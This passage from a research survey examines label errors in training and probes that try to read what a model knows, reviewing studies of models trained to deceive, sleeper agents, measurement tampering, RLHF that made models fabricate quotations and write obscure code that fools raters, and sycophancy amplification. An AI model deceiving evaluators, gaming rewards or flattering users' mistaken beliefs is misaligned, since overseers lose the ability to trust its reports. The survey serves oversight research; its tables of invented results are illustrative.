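*P* is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, and *I* is the number of contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on gold labels. They scored 90.9% against 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions, and 77.0% against 78.1% on checking mathematical solutions. On comparing AI answers, the method scored 68.0%, while fine-tuning on labels from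 human raters scored 65.5%.

The researchers then tested whether any labels of this accuracy would have worked as well. They flipped gold labels at random until their accuracy matched that of the self-generated labels, then showed each set to Llama models as examples in the prompt. The self-generated labels always gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task.

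This seems to contradict the finding that random errors are easy to average out, but the two experiments differ in two ways. Averaging requires many examples, and a prompt has room for few (160 for the answer comparisons). The errors in self-generated labels are also probably ones the model would have made anyway. If a model already gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, labels that are wrong on exactly those items teach it no new errors, whereas 100 random errors mostly contradict its correct answers. If the rater is similar to the model under test, the rater's errors may therefore appear to do little harm, but this isn't evidence that the model resists copying them.

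Results on medical images are also mixed. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared training on an AI model's labels with training on gold labels that had random errors added at the same rate. On two datasets, training on the AI model's labels gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.20 lower. On a set of chest X-rays with 15 possible findings and an error rate of 28.3%, it gave an AUROC 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

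One possible reason is that random flips create more false positives than true ones when a finding is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 36 true positives and 269 false ones. An AI model with the same error rate might spread its errors over the findings in a less damaging way. It's therefore better to match the arms on false positives and false negatives separately, not just on total errors.

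### How the share of wrong labels matters

Experiments that vary the share of wrong labels can test the one-half threshold.

Krestnikov's problems come closest to the case it describes. When a false rule supplied 60% or 80% of the solutions in the mix, a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would always prefer the false solution.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses among fixed options, such as which department should handle a complaint. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with either a random wrong option or the option the model most often confused with the right one.

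*Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on worked solutions instead of labels, and varied how many had flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o with different shares of incorrect data.

| Experiment | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov, one false rule | 60% | Model prefers the false solution in 72% of pairs |
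| Krestnikov, one false rule | 80% | Model prefers the false solution in 90% of pairs |
| Khan and Misri, random errors | 10% | No detectable change in accuracy |
| Khan and Misri, random errors | 20% | Accuracy falls by 3.4 points |
| Khan and Misri, random errors | 40% | Accuracy falls by 8.7 points |
| Khan and Misri, confusable option | 20% | Accuracy falls by 7.4 points |
| *Shape of Thought* | 25% | Accuracy falls by 5 points, and further as the share rises |
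| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | 10% | Sharp fall in performance and safety |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Over 50% | Answers become "catastrophically unreliable" |

The rate at which Krestnikov's networks rank the true solution above the false one is on the predicted side of one half, but it changes gradually with the share of false solutions. Even with 80% false solutions, the networks rank the true one higher in a tenth of pairs. This would happen if they learned the frequencies imperfectly.

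Training should tolerate random errors in well over half the labels if the errors are spread over many wrong answers, and results from Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter networks support this. When four random wrong solutions accompanied each correct one, the correct answer kept a 36% share. The other 64% was spread over about eight possible wrong answers, averaging roughly 8% each.

Khan and Misri found harm at error rates well below one half. Suppose Laya, choosing among 12 options, gives the right one a 60% chance and the runner-up 40%. If a fifth of the labels change at random, the gap between the two options in the labels shrinks from 20 points to about 16. If the two options are swapped in a fifth of cases, it shrinks to 12. The right option still leads in both cases, but a smaller lead is easier to miss with fewer than 3,000 examples. Laya had only one run for each kind of error, and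 Khan and Misri chose the confusable options using the test items, which could exaggerate the harm those options caused.

The sharp fall at 10% in GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the threshold. Wrong answers may have made up more than half of the training data for particular kinds of question. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning caused *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports signs of this. If emergent misalignment caused the fall, false reports would not be concentrated where the wrong labels were. Matched controls could distinguish between the two explanations.

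A more direct test of the threshold would vary the share of wrong labels within one kind of item. The experimenter could label 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the path-flaw functions "correct" and adjust the number of scattered errors elsewhere to keep the total constant. Running each version with a small and a large training set would also test the limited-data explanation. If that explanation is right, the switch from true to false reports should be gradual with the small set. With the large set, it should become abrupt and move close to the point where half of the path-flaw functions are mislabeled.

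## Check whether an elicitation method fails where the labels were wrong

An elicitation method that learns from the engineers' labels may draw out their opinion of the code instead of what the model has worked out about it. If it does, it should fail mainly on functions with the path flaw.

### Localised loss

To measure this, an experimenter can record one model's activations on a set of functions and fit three probes to them. The probes differ only in their labels, which follow the same pattern as the three training arms described earlier. Each probe then judges new functions with the path flaw and new matched controls. Invented results might look like this:

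| Labels used to fit the probe | Accuracy on path-flaw functions | Accuracy on matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 93% |
| Errors concentrated on path-flaw functions | 61% | 91% |
| The same number of errors at random | 88% | 91% |

The *localised loss* is the accuracy that faulty labels cost on blind-spot items, minus the accuracy they cost on the controls:

localised loss = (clean − faulty, on blind-spot items) − (clean − faulty, on controls).

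With concentrated errors, the probe's accuracy falls by 92 − 61 = 31 points on path-flaw functions and 93 − 91 = 2 points on the controls, so the localised loss is 31 − 2 = 29 points. Subtracting the loss on the controls removes general damage. For example, faulty labels might make the probe more likely to answer "correct" about any code, but that would also lower its accuracy on the controls, because they are flawed functions too.

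The random-error arm shows how much of the 29-point loss is due to where the errors were. Its localised loss is (92 − 88) − (93 − 91) = 2 points, perhaps because the activations represent the path flaw more weakly, so any label noise makes it harder to detect. The other 27 points are due to the placement of the errors. If random errors had cut accuracy on path-flaw functions to 65%, their localised loss would be 25 points, and only 4 points would be due to placement. The clean and concentrated arms alone can't distinguish these cases.

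The estimate combines four accuracies, so it is less precise than any one of them. With 200 functions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around 29 points runs from about 20 to 38 if we treat the four accuracies as independent. Testing the probes on the same functions usually narrows the interval. Refitting each probe on several samples of the training functions shows how much the estimate depends on the training sample.

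Training a model on wrong labels may damage what it knew, and probing a fixed model avoids this problem. All three probes here read the same activations, and the probe trained on clean labels scored 92%, so the activations contain the information. The loss must therefore come from the probe, and it is not evidence that the model's own reports are false. The experimenter can repeat the test on a copy of the model that has been trained on the engineers' labels. The engineers' opinion is probably easier to find in that copy's activations, so the same wrong labels may mislead a probe more.

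A small localised loss doesn't necessarily mean the probe has found the truth. If the engineers passed every path-flaw function, a probe that learned their judgment perfectly would score close to 0% on such functions, far below the 61% in the example. But a simple probe may score higher than that only because it can't represent an exception for one kind of flaw.

### Models that give known wrong answers

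*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, provides an early test bed for elicitation methods. The researchers assembled 12 sets of yes/no questions, each with the true answers and with wrong answers that follow a rule. For addition, the rule accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so it counts 23 + 14 = 47 as true. For judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the rule depends on whether words such as "not" or "never" appear. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each set separately, which produced 96 models. These learned to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the wrong rule when it contained "Bob".

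The main test used probes fitted on the easiest quarter of the items in Alice's prompts and scored on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers but needs the truth on hard items, where the model's reports are unreliable. The best probe used *contrast pairs*, two copies of each question that end in opposite answers. Its average AUROC against the true answers was 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. More capable models generally gave better results.

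That AUROC covers all of Bob's hard items, including those on which his rule happens to be right. In another test, without the change in difficulty, Mallen and colleagues scored only items on which Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 meant the probe followed Alice and 0 meant it followed Bob. Probes fitted on Alice's prompts mostly still gave the true answer on Bob's, and the best recovered 89% of the gap.

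Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer whose margin over an AUROC of 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on held-out items of the kind used for fitting. This rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

The test also included two methods that fit a probe without labels. One was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022. The other, CRC, takes the main direction in which the activations of the two copies in each contrast pair differ. Each recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy items. When fitted on all the items, from both characters' prompts, CCS recovered 15% and CRC 36%. Both methods can be fitted on items nobody can label, but here the extra items made them recover less of the gap.

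*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent language model, and with a transformer of similar size. In both, probes fitted on Alice's easy items predicted the true answers to Bob's hard ones, and the label-free probes did worse when fitted on all contexts. The pattern therefore appears in both architectures, although the question sets and the training method were the same.

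Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious items instead of correcting them. They collected the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy items and measured how far a new item's scores departed from these. The best version separated Bob's hard items from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It might have done this partly by detecting the name in the prompt, but it did worst on three sets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that the change in behaviour mattered more.

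### Probes fitted on wrong labels

The probe that recovered 75% of the gap was trained on correct labels. Its success shows that a model can represent the correct answer in its activations while giving a false one, but it does not show what a probe would learn from labels that contain a rater's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues calculated the floor by fitting a probe to final-layer activations from Bob's prompts with Bob's labels, then scoring it against the truth on his hard items. Its average AUROC was 0.53. A probe fitted to final-layer activations from Bob's prompts with the true labels reached about 0.86. So the activations contained nearly all the information needed, but the wrong labels trained the first probe to track something other than the truth. On subtraction problems, the floor was 0.37, which means that the probe's ranking was partly reversed.

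They also applied probes fitted on Bob's labels to Alice's prompts, where the model answers truthfully. These probes did not follow the model's output either. On items where Alice and Bob disagree, this suggests that the probes tended to predict Bob's wrong answers. In this experiment, probes generally predicted the kind of answer they were fitted on, whether true or false.

Fine-tuning had taught these models to produce Bob's answers, which probably made the answers easy to find in the activations. Mistakes the model never learned to produce may be harder for a probe to pick up. In their weak-to-strong generalization experiments, Burns and colleagues froze the larger models and fitted linear probes on the smaller models' faulty labels. The results were qualitatively similar to those from fine-tuning the whole model, though accuracy was lower. They stopped fitting when agreement with the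 faulty labels peaked on held-out data, which may have favoured probes that shared the smaller models' mistakes. Their main measure was overall test accuracy, which can't show whether the losses were concentrated on the items with wrong labels.

In the earlier experiment with simple classifiers on science questions, the student was itself a probe. It copied the rater's errors when it could represent them and averaged out random ones, so a blind spot that a linear probe can recognise should cause a large, localised loss. None of these experiments compares a planted blind spot with matched controls. That comparison would take little compute, because the experimenter can record activations once and fit thousands of probes to them.

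### Perfect aliasing

Fitting the probe only on items whose labels are certainly right may fail as a precaution. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
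|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the true bit is always the prescribed answer, so fitting a probe to detect either one uses the same labels and gives the same probe. Ally trials therefore can't show which of the two the probe will follow when they differ. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC against one is 1 minus its AUROC against the other.

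Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 against the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly but in reverse. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The 0.006 therefore does not show that training erased the truth or hid it from probes.

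The same ambiguity affects a probe for code. On functions that the engineers judged correctly, their opinion matches the truth, so a probe fitted there could be following either. If path-flaw functions are added, the engineers' opinion fits the data better when those functions have the engineers' labels, and the truth fits better when they have gold labels. Leaving out the functions that the engineers may have misjudged stops the data from favoring their opinion but doesn't make it favor the truth.

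A similar problem occurs in image classification. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) altered standard datasets so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label perfectly, for instance by always showing waterbirds against water. A classifier that used only the background could therefore fit the training data perfectly. The paper's remedy is to train several different classifiers that all fit the data, then use a little additional data to choose among them. An experimenter could likewise fit several probes that agree on the engineers' reliable labels, find functions where the probes disagree, and ask experts to check those functions.

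Factors other than the labels determine how the tie breaks. In the trained models whose ally-fitted probes reversed at the final layer, probes at earlier layers could still read the true bit on rival trials. This agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found in middle and later layers. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit, and their final-layer probes didn't reverse (AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969). Good accuracy on the fitting items therefore doesn't predict how a probe will behave in a blind spot.

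The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 overstates what one can conclude about separating the labels. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth, while the other probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. A developer who hasn't yet discovered a blind spot also has no gold labels for it. An experimenter could test how many gold labels are needed by adding 5, 20 or 100 correctly labelled path-flaw functions while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

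The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model had worked out. In a variant, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe on a version of Gemma instructed to deceive rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay makes simple copying unlikely in the variant. But the instructed models deceived rivals only some of the time, and reinforcement learning never produced a model that did so reliably with an inferred bit.

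A probe that can read the truth from a model's activations passes as a knowledge check, but it leaves open whether that knowledge affects the model's false reports. Jayabahu took the direction the successful probe had found and added it to the trained Gemma model's activations at several strengths, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Refitting the probe for each condition

Fitting a new probe for each model or prompt can also make comparisons between them misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals and used one as the reference. A probe fitted under the reference wording and then kept fixed had rival AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes refitted on ally trials for each of those 14 wordings had rival AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which makes it look as if some wordings had reversed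 the model's representation of the truth.

In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. The model and its activations were the same for both, so the difference came entirely from the probe. Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread either. The model deceived rivals about 80% of the time under two wordings, but the refitted probes for those wordings scored 0.998 and 0.080.

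This matters for localised loss when the experimenter compares probes on copies of the model trained on different labels. A probe refitted to each copy can fail because training changed the activations or because fitting happened to pick a different one of the tied probes. The experimenter should also apply the clean-label copy's probe, unchanged, to the other copies. If that probe still works in the blind spot where the refitted one fails, the activations still encode the truth in much the same form.

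If the fixed probe fails too, the model may still represent the truth, but differently. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on stated bits to inferred ones, its AUROC dropped as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Neither kind of probe is reliable alone, so a report should give both results. Other researchers have seen probes fail after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, but Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains those failures.

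### Gold labels and the model's own opinion

Even when every label is a gold label, a probe may track something that usually agrees with the labels, such as the model's own opinion of its answers, which Lu (2026) studied in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The main analysis included only questions where the model gave both verdicts with at least 70% confidence.

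The informative items are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher. Lu built a probe by subtracting the average activations on wrong answers from the average on right ones, without using the model's opinions. When Lu fitted the probe on one subject and applied it to the other, it followed the model's opinion instead of correctness in all eight cases (four models, each tested in both directions).

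This is a failure if the probe is meant to find out whether an answer is true. But a probe meant to detect misreports should follow what the model itself considers true, and the model may be sincerely mistaken on these items. In a test of localised loss, a low score on blind-spot items could therefore mean that the probe is working and the model lacks the answer. The clean-label arm guards against this only on average, so the experimenter still needs to check whether the model knows the answer to each item. Asking the model to judge its own answer is not a safe substitute, because a model trained on the engineers' labels might also repeat the engineers' opinion there. Lu's items are also a selected group, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

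Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make a related objection to standard probes. Labels come from what people know, so a probe fitted on them may reflect the labels instead of the model's knowledge. For example, people can use a map to label "Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis to judge the statement. A probe with only two outputs will still call it true or false. They therefore add a third output for statements the model has no basis to judge, and train it partly on invented places, medicines and words. For code, a third output could separate flaws the model missed from flaws it detected but reported falsely.

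### Methods that need no labels from the rater

A label-free probe avoids training on wrong labels, but it can still go wrong where the raters were wrong. Its localised loss on a fixed model can't show this, because changing the labels changes nothing and the loss is therefore zero by definition. The experimenter instead has to vary how prominent the rater's opinion is in the activations, for example by stating it in the prompt or by training the model on it.

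*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the principle behind CCS can't single out knowledge. CCS looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its opposite, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to one, with one of them close to zero. For any division of the questions into two groups, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 in one group and the reverse in the other. It would meet both conditions exactly on every question, so no probe could do better. A probe that separates code the engineers would pass from code they would reject therefore fits as well as one that separates sound code from flawed code. The proof shows that such probes exist, but which one the fitting procedure finds depends on other things, such as which feature is most prominent in the activations.

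The researchers then tested this by asking whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the label-free probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes detected the word perfectly. When the prompt instead stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might have learned only to detect whether two words in the prompt matched, so this isn't clear evidence that they represented her beliefs.

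Another of their experiments comes closer to a blind spot. The task was to choose the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies while doing well on the other 13 topics. They differed from the successful probes only in their random starting values. The other label-free methods remained highly accurate on companies, so the effect depends on the method. To calculate a localised loss here, the experimenter can replace the clean and faulty labels in the formula with prompts in which Alice answers everything correctly and prompts in which she errs on companies.

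In all of these experiments, a probe fitted with correct labels worked well, but that is little help in a blind spot, where correct labels are missing. A popular alternative is *easy-to-hard generalization*, which trains the method on easy items with correct labels in the hope that it will also work on hard ones.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the method had to identify the right one. The researchers then added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random. With Llama 3.1 8B, the effect depended on the feature.

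| Feature added to a random solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | Falls by more than 10 points |
| It has extra punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
| It is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that a stated opinion does more harm than punctuation or tense because it is more prominent to the model. This is worrying for the human-simulator problem, since training on people's judgments encourages a model to represent what they think.

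The character's opinion in this test was unrelated to the truth, so a probe that tracked it would be right only half the time, and its failure would be easy to see. Real raters are right more often. If engineers judge 90% of functions correctly, a probe that tracks their opinion could score better overall than a noisier probe that tracks the truth.

Distracting features can also occur naturally. In one dataset, each political statement had a label for accuracy and another for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly all the methods still gave answers that matched its political leaning more closely than its accuracy. In online comments, the methods similarly tended to pick up toxicity rather than sexual explicitness. The methods find whatever distinction the model represents most strongly, and the wording of the question often doesn't change which one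 they find.

Canavan and colleagues tried to do better in two ways. They fitted a probe on unlabelled hard items and labelled easy ones together, and they combined many label-free probes in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. Both methods helped in some cases, such as on the political statements, but neither was reliable. They did not test fine-tuning or the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used, so their results don't show whether those methods work.

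Elicitation methods may also do poorly when flaws are rare. In a test of safe and malicious computer commands, almost every method stayed at or below an AUROC of 0.75 when at least 99% of the items used for fitting were safe. The exception was a probe trained only on easy true and false statements about which number is larger. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Code in a blind spot may be just as rare, so a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed functions can make a label-free method look better than it would be in use, and a developer without gold labels would not notice the difference.

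### Trusted and untrusted measurements

Developers sometimes know on which items the rater can be trusted, even if they don't know where it fails. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for this situation. Each item has several automatic checks, which together stand in for the rater. The checks always match the truth on a *trusted* set of simple items, but on a larger *untrusted* set, all of an item's checks may pass even though the true answer is no. An elicitation method may use the check results but no gold labels from the untrusted set, and is scored by its AUROC at ranking items that deserve to pass above those that pass wrongly.

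In the code dataset, the checks are software tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns double the first passes tests that compute 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines and excludes incorrect ones that pass some of the tests. In that set, a function works exactly when it passes the tests, so the two properties are again perfectly aliased for any probe fitted there. In another dataset, of stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, probes fitted on the trusted set did score well below 0.5 on the untrusted set.

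Roger and colleagues had more success using the fact that the checks sometimes contradict one another, which can be seen without knowing the truth. If some checks pass and others fail, something has probably interfered with them. They trained a probe to recognise such items, hoping it would also detect cases where every check was fooled. This was the best technique on the stories and clearly beat simple baselines on a third dataset, about properties of texts, but in both cases it fell well short of a probe fitted on gold labels. On the code dataset, no technique closed much of the gap.

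A similar method for code review would use several engineers or sets of tests with different weaknesses, and fit a probe on the functions they disagree about. A flaw that they all always miss produces no disagreement, so the probe could detect it only if it resembles, in the model's activations, flaws that some engineers or tests catch.

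## Run the test with human raters and feedback training

When the raters are people and nobody has planted their mistakes, the experimenter has to measure where they go wrong. How often people approve a false answer depends on both the item and how the answer reads. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the assessors relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. An experimenter who measures people's errors on short, plain answers may therefore underestimate how many they make on long, polished ones.

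Reward training also lets a model find rater mistakes that don't appear in any label. In the earlier example, engineers who usually blamed symbolic links would also have accepted an answer about file permissions. Searching their labels would not reveal that mistake, so the raters also have to judge what the model produces after training.

### The main human study

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on two tasks. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the reading task, the model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. The gold labels came from three to five people with no time limit. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's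 tests (34 on average).

The researchers first trained two models with seven billion parameters, one for each task, to imitate sample answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments for and against such answers.
- A general reward model, also for reading, had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI answers.
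- For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with human judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63) and better than the gold labels did (0.49).

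To judge the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers after a trial, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. The raters earned more for correct judgments, didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and never saw the same question twice.

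In all three settings, people approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly more often correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

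The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. There were about 100 such questions per setting. If each answer received one judgment, the margin of error on each rise is roughly 13 points, so the rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters don't explain the rises either. The raters also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

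The raters' comments and the answers themselves suggest how training had this effect. The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and it no longer drifted into arguing for the other answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which forced raters to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the rater wrote. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the rater found its fault because the code was easier to read. The trained programs' success on the raters' easy tests is unsurprising, since the reward depended on two easy tests.

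### Training on true correctness, and a failed probe

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold labels as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, but people's approval of their answers rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

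The comparison is cleaner for programming than for reading. In programming, both rewards came from tests and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. In reading, the gold reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so nothing encouraged better arguments. Raters often marked the resulting answers "unsure". A reward that scored arguments accurately might also have made the model more persuasive when it was wrong.

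The researchers then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. On the programming model trained with the flawed reward, even the best of many versions did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that detect planted deception may fail on errors that arise in ordinary training. But a probe can detect a wrong program only if the model's activations distinguish it from a correct one, so this probe would have failed if the model didn't represent its program as wrong.

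### Whether the wrong answers were misreports

The study shows that training found weaknesses in the raters. It includes no knowledge check, so the wrong answers need not be misreports.

In the reading task, the model's answers were probably mostly guesses. It was right about half the time both before and after training, as expected from guessing between two answers. Each question had only one wrong answer, so when the model was wrong both times, it had chosen the same answer and only its argument had changed. The rise in false approval therefore measures how much better the arguments became at hiding an error, not whether the errors moved to questions that people find hard to judge.

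For programming, a knowledge check could give the model an input on which its program fails, then ask what the program will print and whether that output is right. In the reading task, invented quotations are good candidates for misreports, because a model with the whole passage could tell that a quotation isn't there.

However, the reading model usually did not have the whole passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to a few hundred tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, and it judged 88.6% of the cut passages in the training set too short to settle the question. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and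 colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full text, switched to a newer model that can read long passages, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training. In a further run, they kept the other changes but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking, by which they mean accuracy falling as the reward rises, disappeared. This makes it hard to accept their statement that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too.

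Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would still have approved more wrong answers. A model's arguments can become more persuasive even while its accuracy stays at chance. They reran only one of the three settings. In programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

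In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that nothing in the training prompted or explicitly rewarded the model for deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier work the original study imitated had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a copy of the critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the original paper presented its setup as natural, and that papers citing it treated it as natural too.

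The critique weakens the claim that standard training has this effect, especially for reading. It leaves intact the finding that people who had the passage were fooled more often by these particular models. Its most important result for misreports is that the model often lacked the evidence it needed during training, so ignorance is the most likely explanation for most wrong answers in the reading task.

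### Agreement with users' mistaken beliefs

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Sycophancy allows a more direct test of location, because a user can state a false belief in one prompt and leave it out of another.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on feedback makes it worse. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake and the rest correct it. In an idealised version of reward training, each answer with reward *r* becomes more or less common in proportion to e^(β*r*), where β is the strength of training. Let *m*₁ be the average of this weight over the agreeing answers and *m*₀ its average over the correcting ones. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

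*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/(*pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀).

Agreement rises exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The size of the rise also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If *m*₁ is three times *m*₀, a model that agreed half the time will agree 75% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only about 3%. Raters' preferences therefore do the most harm where the model was already inconsistent.

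Raters could favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, using independent raters would reduce sycophancy, but the researchers did not test this.

The researchers measured how often reward models score agreement with a mistake above a correction. For each prompt with a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased false agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers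 had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

When a reward model selects the answers, false agreement grows where the reward model errs. This is partly built in, because the same kind of score is used to define the error and to pick the answer. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, Shapira and colleagues report only that it agreed more often across all prompts combined. They did not separate the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, so some of the false agreement may come from ignorance rather than misreporting.

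### Models that had the fact in front of them

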